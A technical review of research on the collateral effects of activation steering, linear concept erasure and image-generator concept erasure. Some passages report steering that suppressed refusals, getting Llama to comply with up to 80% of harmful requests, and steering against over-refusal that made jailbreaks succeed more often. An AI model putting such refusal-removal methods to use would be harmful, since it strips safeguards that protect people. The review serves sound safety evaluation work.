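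Effectiveness = average of (y′ − y)/(1 − y) over the target's datasets

Entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)² over all other datasets)

Steering that raises accuracy from 80% to 85% closes a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, so its effectiveness is 0.25. Entanglement is not scaled by this gap, because a one-point change from a score of 99% would then look very large.

The figures below show entanglement in percentage points, averaged over methods and models. They exclude political views, for which neither direction of change counts as better or worse.

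| Measured category | Steering against refusal | Steering against hallucination | Steering against bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviors | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Normative judgment | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | target | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | target |
| Refusal | target | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Suppressing refusal caused the most change in other behaviors. The models became more sycophantic and did more to befriend the user and prolong the conversation. Other effects depended on the model. Llama became much more likely to endorse toxic statements and much worse at answering simple moral questions, while Qwen hardly changed on either.

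The refusal column probably understates how much else changes when steering works, because its average includes many models that still refused almost everything. On validation prompts, DIM and ACE made Llama comply with 80% and 65% of harmful requests, but the other three methods reached only 1 to 7%.

Steering Llama against hallucination with either CAA or PCA reduced unsupported claims, but CAA increased contradictions of the supplied text while PCA reduced them. Steering against hallucination also shifted political views to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama. Steering against bias closed less than 20% of the gap, perhaps because the models already scored well, but it still changed hallucination rates in Gemma and Qwen. In a further experiment, steering Llama toward better moral judgments with ACE or CAA made it more biased.

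Siu and colleagues also compare methods by dividing effectiveness by entanglement. This ratio can make a weak method look strong, since 7% effectiveness with 1% entanglement scores the same as 70% with 10%. LAT scored above 7 for bias in two models despite its small effect on bias.

### What the entanglement score hides

Squaring the changes removes their sign and mixes broad changes with concentrated ones. These three invented models have the same entanglement:

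| | Sycophancy | Brand bias | Morality | Misconceptions | Entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | 6 |
| Model B | +6 | +6 | +6 | +6 | 6 |
| Model C | −12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Model B improved on everything, but the squared score doesn't show this because squaring removes the sign of each change. An appendix to *SteeringSafety* addresses this problem by splitting the score into a harmful and a beneficial part. Of 990 off-target changes, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes were larger and made up 84.3% of the squared total. The main exception was epistemic integrity under refusal steering, where 70% of the squared change was beneficial.

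Noise is a separate problem, because a square is never negative. Each social-behavior dataset has about 110 prompts. Suppose steering has no average effect, but any disturbance flips the verdict on 10% of prompts, half of them for better and half for worse. The change on one prompt is then +1, −1 or 0, with a variance of 0.10, and the average over 110 prompts has a standard error of

√(0.10/110) = 0.030

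or 3.0 percentage points. The expected square is 9.1, so entanglement comes out near 3 when the true average effect is zero. With 750 prompts, as in the morality dataset, the same rate of flips gives only 1.2. Small datasets therefore look more entangled than large ones.

Subtracting 9.1 from the squared scores for social behaviors and taking square roots lowers the score from 12.9 to 12.5 for refusal steering, from 4.2 to 2.9 for hallucination steering, and from 3.7 to 2.1 for bias steering. The conclusion about refusal would hold even if the rate were much higher than the assumed 10%, but the smaller figures might not. Noise would also split about evenly between harm and benefit. The effect of bias steering on hallucination looks much like noise, with an entanglement of 2.2 and a harmful share of 52%.

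This noise comes from which prompts happen to be in the dataset, so running the unsteered model twice would not reveal it. The models answered at temperature 0, which makes them pick the most probable token every time, so the two runs would agree. One remedy is to subtract each dataset's squared standard error before averaging. Another is to compute the same score for many random directions. Siu and colleagues test individual changes for significance, with a correction for false discoveries, but the entanglement score includes every change, significant or not.

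### Filtering vectors and steering only some prompts

Before choosing a layer and strength, Siu and colleagues discard any setting that changes the model's output too much on harmless instructions. Their limit is an average KL divergence of 0.1, measured on the probabilities for the first token of the answer.

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) illustrates how much change such a limit allows. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence roughly quadrupled each time the steering strength doubled, from 0.019 at strength 10 to 0.076 at 20 and 0.303 at 40. Random directions of the same length gave 0.011, 0.041 and 0.181. At strength 20, which is within the limit, accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions fell from 42.3% to 40.0%, a drop of about one standard error, and random directions had a comparable effect.

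Removing the filter made steering more effective against refusal and hallucination, but often more than doubled entanglement. The filter seems safer partly because it prevents steering from working. With the filter, the best LAT setting made Llama comply with 1% of harmful validation prompts, compared with 58% without it. No setting passed the filter for DIM on Gemma-2-2B, so the refusal results leave that combination out. The filter made almost no difference for bias, where 28 of the 30 combinations of method, model and type of bias used the same setting with or without it.

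Conditional steering compares each prompt's activations with a reference vector and steers only if their cosine similarity falls on the chosen side of a threshold. When the target was refusal, it was as effective as unfiltered steering, and its entanglement was close to that of filtered steering. When the target was hallucination, it was usually the most effective setting and added little entanglement.

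Conditional steering reduces average side effects by steering fewer prompts, but it doesn't reduce them on the prompts it steers. If it steers 10% of prompts and lowers a score by 20 points on those, the average falls by only 2 points. It can also steer the wrong prompts. Conditional steering against hallucination made Llama answer some harmful requests, show more bias and do worse on moral questions.

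It also did poorly for bias. Siu and colleagues attribute this to the bias prompts resembling the harmless instructions used to set the threshold. This explanation fits Gemma better than Llama. On Llama, the gate separated the two with an F1 score (an accuracy measure that equals 1 when there are no errors) of at least 0.96 for implicit bias. Perhaps the gate opened on other multiple-choice tests because they look like the bias questions.

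### Three kinds of specificity

The prompts in a test can matter as much as the behaviors. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied models that refuse too much, for example by declining to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering should make such a model answer the harmless question and still refuse the dangerous one. They divide specificity, the property of changing only the target, into three parts:

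- General specificity: the model stays fluent and keeps its scores on unrelated tasks, here MMLU and grade-school mathematics.
- Control specificity: closely related behaviors stay the same, so the model still refuses harmful requests.
- Robust specificity: those related behaviors also hold up under unusual or hostile prompts, such as harmful requests with a jailbreak in front.

Researchers tested five steering methods on models with up to eight billion parameters. All five reduced excessive refusal and mostly preserved general abilities and ordinary refusals of harmful requests. However, jailbreaks succeeded substantially more often, even when the researchers built the steering vectors with refusing harmful requests as part of the goal.

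Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely on a supplied document over their own memory when the two conflicted. The steered models still answered correctly from memory when they had no document, but they made more mistakes when given irrelevant or misleading text.

Robust specificity is the effect τ on a related behavior, averaged over a different population of prompts. Steering can have an estimated effect of zero on plain harmful requests and still have a large effect on jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks and found that none included a test of robust specificity and only two included any test of related behaviors. The matrices of Ong and colleagues don't measure it either, because their borderline-harmful prompts include no jailbreaks.

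### Unrelated answers and correlated values

A target score can improve for the wrong reason. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) compares the effects of steering models away from social stereotypes in pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, and in fine-tuned ones. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned models.

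An overall score could improve even as stereotypes become more common. In a hypothetical example, 40% of a model's answers are stereotyped, 40% are not and 20% are unrelated to the question. Steering that works might change these to 30%, 50% and 20%. Steering that only removes unrelated answers might give 48%, 48% and 4%. The share of answers without stereotypes rises by 10 points in the first case and 8 in the second, but in the second case the share with stereotypes also rises by 8. The suggested cause of the result, still a hypothesis, is that fine-tuning squeezes activations into fewer directions, which would make behaviors harder to separate. Whatever the cause, the result is a reason not to assume that a vector tested on a pretrained model will behave the same way in the assistant built from it.

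Some couplings between attributes may come from the human text that models learn from. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) steered three models of three to four billion parameters along two axes from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their values. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival to self-expression values.

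They turned survey questions into dilemmas with two options. For example, instead of asking how important religion is, they asked whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They then compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A and B, so they didn't need a judge. Their entanglement ratio, which is unrelated to the score in *SteeringSafety*, is the size of the shift along the unintended axis divided by the size of the shift along the intended one. It was 0.72 in Llama, 0.77 in Gemma and 0.81 in Qwen. Adding a prompt that described a particular country's values lowered the ratio to 0.53 in Llama but lowered it only slightly in the other two.

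The two axes are also correlated across countries (r = 0.474), and Dang and colleagues suggest that the coupling in the models mirrors this. The resemblance is loose, because the ratio and the correlation measure different things. A ratio of 0.72 means that a shift of 1 along the intended axis comes with a shift of 0.72 along the other. A correlation of 0.474 means that countries one standard deviation higher on one axis are, on average, 0.474 standard deviations higher on the other. The ratio also ignores direction, so it would be the same if the second axis had moved opposite to the human pattern. The correlation describes differences between countries, not what happens when someone's values change, and those differences could arise because wealth affects both axes. A better test would use many pairs of values, including some that are uncorrelated among people, and check whether steering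 one value in an uncorrelated pair leaves the other unchanged.

Similar couplings appear when models are steered by prompting alone. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) reports that when a prompt asks for harder-to-read text without specifying formality, models also make the text more formal. Difficult texts are often formal, so the models may be following a pattern in ordinary writing. If so, a more precise steering vector would not necessarily remove the coupling.

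### Small models, chosen lists and model judges

These experiments used open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The results don't suggest that collateral changes vanish with size. Ong and colleagues found more significant effects in Gemma-3-12B than in Gemma-3-4B, and *SteeringSafety* reports that social behaviors were the most sensitive to refusal steering in Qwen models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. But two or three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and model families differ so much that a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

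The share of behaviors affected depends on which behaviors are measured. Many of the 67 behaviors involve adding something to an answer, such as examples, exercises, documentation or next steps, and a list with fewer of these might show a weaker elaboration pattern. Reasoning appears almost unaffected in *SteeringSafety*, where the answers were single letters and the models had no chance to reason step by step. Steering cultural values lowered the three models' scores on a multilingual version of MMLU by 2 to 4 points.

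Effect sizes are less certain in the studies that rely on judges. For the social behaviors in *SteeringSafety*, earlier work found that judges' agreement with people averaged 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.92 for refusal. Siu and colleagues advise treating the social results as trends, although these are the largest effects they report. The cultural study needed no judge because the model chose between two letters, but those choices may not predict what it would write at length.

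These measurements miss behaviors that nobody thought to list. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a way to search for them. The method compares a model's answers to matched prompts before and after an intervention, looks for differences without a fixed list, and tests them while controlling the false discovery rate. The results still depend on the prompts, since a change in how a model discusses drug doses will not show up in answers about travel.

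## What is lost when a concept is erased from a model's representations?

Erasing a concept usually also removes some of the information correlated with it in the data. If most engineers in a set of biographies are men, removing gender from a model's representations of those biographies also removes some information about who is an engineer. The loss is small when the correlation is weak, but it can be total when the correlation is strong.

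### Iterative null-space projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced an early erasure method, iterative null-space projection (INLP). It has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the representations. The classifier has a weight vector w and bases its prediction on the dot product w·x, where x is a representation.
2. Remove the part of every representation that lies along w, so that w·x becomes 0. That classifier now gives the same answer for every input.
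3. Train a new classifier on the projected representations and project again.
4. Stop when no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.

The repetition is necessary because several directions can each carry part of the concept. If the concept has two values, each round removes one dimension.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on GloVe word vectors to remove gender associations. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but because INLP protects only against linear classifiers, a small neural network still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy.

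An invented example shows how repeated rounds of INLP can destroy other information. Of 100 men, 80 are engineers and 20 are nurses, and of 100 women, 20 are engineers and 80 are nurses. Each person's representation consists of a profession score, which is 1 for engineers and −1 for nurses, and a gender score, which is 1 for men and −1 for women. The first classifier predicts gender from the gender score, so INLP sets that score to zero. But the profession score still predicts gender correctly for 80% of people, so the second round sets it to zero too, which erases the information about profession.

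A single well-chosen projection does less damage than repeated ones. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, removed only the difference between the two gender groups' mean vectors. This hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the nearest neighbors of randomly chosen words.

### LEACE and linear guardedness

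Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly when a linear erasure succeeds. Linear guardedness means that no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess, whichever convex loss (a class that includes the usual training losses) one uses to score it. They proved that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean representation. An equivalent condition is that the representation x has zero covariance with the concept z:

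Cov(x, z) = 0

A linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output at the group's mean. With a convex loss, variation around that average can only add to the expected loss. If all the groups have the same mean, the classifier cannot achieve a lower expected loss than a constant prediction.

Many transformations meet this condition. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, chooses the one that moves the representations least. For representations with a mean of zero, it finds the matrix P that minimizes

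E‖Px − x‖² subject to Cov(Px, z) = 0

The solution has a closed form, so it needs no repeated training:

P = I − W⁺ΠW

Here W rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, Π projects onto the directions that covary with the concept after this rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, this is the same as predicting z from x with a linear regression, then subtracting from each coordinate of x the part that the prediction explains.

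In the invented example, the regression predicts gender from the gender score g alone. The covariance between g and the profession score p is 0.6, so LEACE replaces p with p − 0.6g and g with 0.

| Group | People | Profession score before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male engineers | 80 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Female engineers | 20 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Male nurses | 20 | −1 | −1.6 |
| Female nurses | 80 | −1 | −0.4 |

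Men and women now both average zero, so the scores satisfy linear guardedness. Engineers still score above zero and nurses below it, which is much better than INLP's result. But the gap between male engineers and female nurses, who together make up 80% of the people, has shrunk from 2 to 0.8. Real scores are noisy, so a smaller gap leads to more mistakes in predicting profession.

### A test against random erasure

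Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to find out how much language models rely on information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb. They erased this information from the input to every layer of seven models and measured how well the models still predicted text. As a control, they removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. They also tried spectral attribute removal (SAL), an earlier method that guarantees linear guardedness but doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates. The table gives the prediction loss for four of the models in bits per byte, where lower is better.

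| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Random erasure had almost no effect, so the models seem to depend on the directions that encode parts of speech. LEACE and SAL both remove all linear information about parts of speech, so the additional loss under SAL is probably collateral damage.

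Some of the loss under LEACE is probably collateral too. The last row shows the loss of a predictor that uses token frequencies but not context. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do better than this predictor, but three of the four Pythia models did worse. The control is also weaker than it looks because it matches the number of dimensions that LEACE removes but not the variance along them, and representations probably vary more along the directions that carry parts of speech than along random ones.

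Collateral damage can also lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about how a model works. In BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17. Erasing part-of-speech information from one layer at a time had its largest effect at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. Belrose and colleagues trust the LEACE result more, because the effect of removing hundreds of dimensions is hard to attribute to one concept.

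### How a gender classifier picks up profession

The invented INLP example assumed that the first classifier finds only the gender score. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this assumption can fail, because a classifier trained to predict a concept can rely on features of a correlated task even when the concept's own features predict it perfectly.

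They illustrate this with a profession classifier that ignores gender. In this version with invented numbers, each person has a profession score and a gender score, written as a pair in that order. The people whose gender is hardest to tell are a male engineer at (1, 1) and a female nurse at (−1, −1). Everyone else has a gender score of 3 or −3, including a male nurse at (−1, 3) and a female engineer at (1, −3).

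A classifier that uses only the gender score separates the men from the women perfectly, and the closest people are 1 unit from its boundary. A classifier that adds the two scores also separates them perfectly, but the closest people are 1.41 units away. Common training methods produce the second classifier because its margin is wider.

INLP then removes the direction (1, 1), which changes the profession score from p to (p − g)/2. For two engineers, a man at (1, 3) and a woman at (1, −3), the profession score becomes −1 for him and 2 for her. The profession classifier labels anyone with a positive score an engineer. It used to get both right, but now it labels the man a nurse, so removing gender has made a fair classifier unfair.

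To test this on text, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers that did not use the concept and then applied INLP, so any drop in accuracy was collateral damage. In an artificial task, the classifier detected number words and INLP erased sentence length. Accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%) at every level of correlation they tried between the two, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. In a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, erasing the concept of negation words also reduced the classifier to guessing whenever contradiction and negation were correlated.

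Stopping INLP as soon as accuracy drops doesn't solve the problem. When sentence length and number words agreed on 80% of the examples, the classifier already depended on length by the time its accuracy fell. Changing the length shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

Erasing the concept lowered the classifiers' performance even though they had never used it. This also undermines the common inference that a model was using a concept if its performance drops when the concept is erased.

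LEACE doesn't train a classifier this way, so the argument about margins doesn't directly apply. But correlation still affects the group means, which is why LEACE changed the profession scores in the table. Nonlinear methods can also remove information correlated with the erased concept. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes simulated data in which two features were independent of the erased concept and a third depended on it. The independent features remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the third became steadily harder to recover as its dependence on the concept increased.

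### Two overlapping directions

Erasure can also cause damage because the model stores two features in overlapping directions, even if the features are unrelated in the data. Let u and v be directions of length 1 for features A and B, with cosine similarity ρ. Removing B by projecting out v turns u into u − ρv. The squared length of what remains is

1 − 2ρ² + ρ² = 1 − ρ²

so the direction for A keeps a length of √(1 − ρ²).

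One could instead use a slanted projection P that removes v but leaves u unchanged. Because P sends v to zero, it must send u − ρv to u, which stretches a vector of length √(1 − ρ²) to length 1. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) prove in *Hidden, Not Deleted* that every linear map that keeps u and removes v must stretch some vector by at least this factor, 1/√(1 − ρ²).

| Cosine similarity ρ | Length of A after orthogonal removal | Minimum stretch to keep A intact |
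|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 3.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 7.09 |

At a similarity of 0.6, either choice does little damage. At 0.95, the engineer either loses more than two thirds of A's length or more than triples any noise that lies along the stretched direction. If the directions are identical or exactly opposite, no linear map can remove one and keep the other. Overlap also causes problems when engineers add steering vectors, and some methods try to correct for it.

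Samanta and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which two features, A and B, have opposite directions, using small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. In 30 networks where this occurred, removing B's direction raised the average squared error in reconstructing A from 0.020 to 0.046, and erasing B with LEACE raised it to 0.044. Scaling down B's output instead, without changing the four internal numbers, left the error for A at 0.020.

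### Preserving a chosen task

LEACE keeps the overall change small but doesn't take into account which information people need. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, added that requirement. Their method, SPLINCE, looks for the smallest change that satisfies two conditions:

Cov(Px, z) = 0 and Cov(Px, y) = Cov(x, y)

where z is the concept to erase and y is the task to protect. The first condition gives linear guardedness. The second keeps the linear relationship between the representation and the task exactly as it was, which is possible as long as the concept and the task don't covary with the same direction.

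For the engineers and nurses, the profession scores after SPLINCE are 1/(1 − 0.6²), or about 1.56, times the scores after LEACE. LEACE lowers the engineers' average score from 1 to 0.64, and SPLINCE brings it back to 1. But SPLINCE doesn't restore the individual scores, since male engineers now score about 0.63 and female engineers 2.5.

Rescaling adds no information, which limits when SPLINCE can help. Holstege and colleagues prove that SPLINCE and LEACE give identical predictions if a new linear classifier is trained on the erased representations without regularization (a penalty on large weights). The predictions can differ if the new classifier is regularized, or if the rest of the model stays fixed and was trained on inputs at the old scale. In tests with regularized classifiers, SPLINCE's advantage grew as the correlation between concept and task increased.

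Language models are the most useful case because retraining the last layer is usually impractical. Holstege and colleagues tried to stop three Llama models from choosing "he" or "she" based on stereotypes, as with "plumber", while preserving their use of factual gender, as with "waitress". They measured the influence of stereotypes and of factual gender as the factor by which a one-point increase in each score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she", so a factor of 1 means no influence.

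| | Stereotype, Llama 2 7B | Fact, Llama 2 7B | Stereotype, Llama 3 8B | Fact, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three methods removed most of the influence of stereotypes, and SPLINCE kept the most factual influence. However, SPLINCE raised factual influence by about half in Llama 2 7B and lowered it by almost a third in Llama 3 8B, so preserving a covariance in the last layer does not guarantee that behavior is preserved. SPLINCE also sometimes fails in middle layers, where preserving the covariance can badly distort the representations.

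### What erasure leaves within each category

The table of LEACE scores also shows a gender difference within each profession that wasn't there before. All the engineers originally had a profession score of 1. Now the men have 0.4 and the women have 1.6, so anyone who knows that a person is an engineer can tell their gender from the profession score. LEACE equalized the overall averages for men and women by creating this difference.

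He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is unavoidable. If the concept and the task are associated, a representation can satisfy linear guardedness both overall and within every task category only if it loses its linear information about the task. The proof splits the representation's covariance with the concept into a part within categories and a part between them. In the example, after LEACE, the average profession and gender scores are 0.64 and 0.6 for engineers, and −0.64 and −0.6 for nurses. The part between professions is therefore 0.64 × 0.6, or about +0.384, so the total can be zero only if the part within professions is −0.384. SPLINCE has the same problem because it keeps the part between categories by design.

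He and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays. They predicted whether a lung had collapsed while erasing the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. They scored predictions with AUROC, the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

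After LEACE, two common checks suggested that the erasure had worked. A linear classifier for chest tubes scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as the method guarantees. On new images, the best attack using only the representations scored 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attack still scored 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure. Much of that score depended on using a neural network, which linear guardedness doesn't cover; a linear attack scored 0.606.

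Erasure also lowered linear classifiers' AUROC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. He and colleagues proposed TC-LEACE, a version that removes only the differences within each diagnosis. It kept the AUROC for the diagnosis at 0.865 and allowed about as much inference of the erased concept within a diagnosis as LEACE (0.767). For the engineers and nurses, this method would leave the profession score at 1 or −1 and replace the gender score with 0.6 times the profession score, the value predicted from profession alone. However, the representation no longer satisfies linear guardedness overall.

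The benefit of TC-LEACE depends on how strongly the concept and the task are associated. On 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs, it helped mainly with the most strongly associated pairs. Its average benefit across all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Leakage within categories also occurs outside medical imaging. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports that a concept can be hard to predict overall but still readable within task categories. Ravfogel and colleagues warned in 2020 that gender might remain readable within a group such as nurses even after it is erased over a whole dataset. In some experiments, they trained each round's classifier on people from a single profession to reduce this risk.

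### A case with little measurable loss

Erasing a concept can improve a representation when the concept interferes with the task, as language can in multilingual search. Search systems turn each document into a vector, called an embedding, and look for nearby vectors. If the embeddings strongly reflect language, a German court summary will be closer to other German summaries than to the Italian summary of the same case.

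*The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) used LEACE to erase the language or source of documents from ten embedding models. For one model, the share of German and Italian summaries whose nearest neighbor was the matching summary rose from 17.5% to 82.6%.

They then tested two erasers for collateral damage on unrelated tasks. One eraser was trained on congressional bills and newspaper articles, and the other on court summaries. They applied the erasers to two embedding models and found no loss of performance on benchmarks for legal search, news search and sentence similarity. When they chose which directions to remove by how much the embeddings varied along them, instead of by how well the directions predicted the source, performance fell sharply.

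This is a favorable case because language had little to do with content. Many of the court cases appeared in both languages, so removing the difference between languages removed little information about the cases. Fan and colleagues' mathematical argument assumes that the two are uncorrelated, and they acknowledge that erasure can distort the content when they aren't. The benchmarks also wouldn't show losses on tasks that need the erased information, such as identifying a document's source. Results on other data vary. Erasing the source of English news articles didn't help when there were dozens of sources with few articles each, and an earlier study of multilingual search had mixed results.

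### Lost information and changed behavior

An erasure can remove information without changing what a model does. Erasing several random dimensions from every layer of the LLaMA models, for example, left their predictions almost unchanged. A model can also stop showing a feature in its outputs while still representing it. To measure collateral change in language models and image generators, researchers therefore have to score both the model's outputs and what classifiers can read from its activations.

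Samanta and colleagues show that a network can stop reporting a feature it still represents. They trained their small networks to stop reporting feature B while keeping the compressed representation fixed. In the 30 networks with opposite directions, the AUROC of B's output fell from 0.853 to 0.504, which is near chance. Restoring a single number, the bias of that output, raised the AUROC to 0.820. When they also let the representation change, restoring the bias no longer helped, and a linear classifier could barely detect B inside the network, though more flexible classifiers still found traces of it.

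A representation can also lead to different behavior depending on which classifier uses it. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then tested how well a classifier identified each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognized their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they trained a new classifier on the same erased representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement. LEACE had equalized the average representations for men and women over all the biographies, but differences within each profession remained for the new classifier to use.

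## Which related concepts suffer when an image generator is made to forget one?

Erasing a concept from an image generator mostly damages closely related concepts, such as tigers when the target is "cat". Pictures of unrelated things are usually unaffected, although very thorough erasure can damage those too.

A text-to-image generator starts from random noise and removes it over a few dozen steps, while cross-attention layers feed in information from the prompt. To erase a concept such as cats, engineers usually adjust the weights until the prompt "cat" produces what another prompt, often an empty one, used to produce. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and alter the prompt's internal representation while the generator runs.

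These studies are well suited to measuring spillover because each prompt can name one concept, so a classifier can score the erased concept, closely related concepts and unrelated controls separately. Most of the results below come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open generator that is now several years old.

### Cats, tigers and houses

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, built EraseBench, a benchmark of more than 100 concepts. It covers four kinds of relative:

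- things that look alike, such as cats and tigers
- artists with similar styles, such as Van Gogh and Cézanne
- members of one category, such as goldfish and guppies
- things that people mention together, such as the sun and the moon

A language model suggested related concepts, and people removed any that image generators could not draw well. For each remaining concept, the researchers generated ten images from each of more than ten prompts. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, then labelled each image. The table shows the share of images that CLIP recognized before and after five methods erased "cat".

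| Method | Cat | Kitten | Tiger | Lynx | Panther | House, balloon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Receler | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| MACE | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| ESD | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| UCE | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

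Under Receler, the share of recognizable tigers fell from 1.00 to 0.27, while houses and hot air balloons stayed at 1.00. A test that used only houses and balloons as controls would have found no damage. AdvUnlearn kept almost every tiger, but it also kept most of the kittens, so it had not really removed cats. UCE did less damage to panthers than most of the other methods, but nearly half of its cats were still recognizable.

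The cat result is worse than usual for Receler. Across ten erased objects, Receler reduced recognition of lookalikes from 85% to 65%, about the same as ESD, MACE and AdvUnlearn. UCE kept it at 83% but left 42% of the target images recognizable, compared with 8% for Receler. Receler did worse on similar artists, where recognition fell from 69% to 23%. But UCE also had a large effect in some cases. When it erased "goat", the share of recognizable sheep images fell from 99% to 37%.

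Checking only whether concepts are still recognizable also misses a loss of image quality. Eleven people compared 50 pairs of images of concepts that UCE was supposed to leave alone. They generally preferred the unedited model's images and saw fewer distortions in them.

To protect related concepts, Amara and colleagues added concepts such as tiger and panther to the list that the erasure method tries to preserve. This partly restored them, but distortions remained, and the erased cats gradually reappeared as the list grew. The evidence is a set of example images, so it doesn't show how often cats reappeared.

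### Local damage and fragile concepts

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, measured what amounts to a cross-effect matrix. They chose 25 concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. After each erasure they generated 500 images per concept and counted how often the right label was among an image classifier's top five guesses. The damage to concept j from erasing concept e is

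Δ(e, j) = G₀(j) − G_e(j)

where G₀ is the share of recognized images before the erasure and G_e is the share after it.

Most of the large entries in the matrix were between concepts in the same group. Erasing "English springer", a breed of spaniel, damaged images of the other dog breeds and left most of the other groups almost unchanged. As with steering, the matrix was asymmetric, so erasing one concept could damage a second more than erasing the second damaged the first.

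Two concepts, "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small structure that holds church bells), broke the pattern by getting worse whichever concept the researchers erased, including Taylor Swift and Van Gogh. The unedited model already drew both poorly, with only about 60% of the images recognizable. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the fragile concepts were "bell cote" and "projector", which that model also drew poorly. Perhaps any change to the weights harms a concept that the model has barely learned. Researchers could test this with a weight change of the same size that erases nothing, much as steering experiments use a random direction as a control. Until someone runs that test, a poorly drawn concept makes a bad control, because its decline could be mistaken for widespread spillover.

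The damage also depended on what replaced the erased concept. Bui and colleagues tried several kinds of replacement:

| Replacement | Example for "English springer" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | springer spaniel | Least damage, but weak erasure |
| Close relative | Clumber spaniel | Best preservation with effective erasure |
| Broader category | dog | Related breeds still suffered |
| Unrelated or empty | an empty prompt | Similar damage for both |

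A close relative probably works well because the model has less to change. It already draws Clumber spaniels, which look much like springers. The top-five scoring may overstate how well this works, though, because a model that drew one generic spaniel for several breeds could still get credit for each of them.

Choosing replacements by hand is slow, so the researchers built a method, AGE, that searches for a suitable mixture of nearby concepts during training. After they used it to erase five of ten object classes at once, the classifier still recognized the other five in 95.6% of images, compared with 97.6% before erasure and 79.9% for the best earlier method. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, recognition fell further, from 98.2% to 83.4%.

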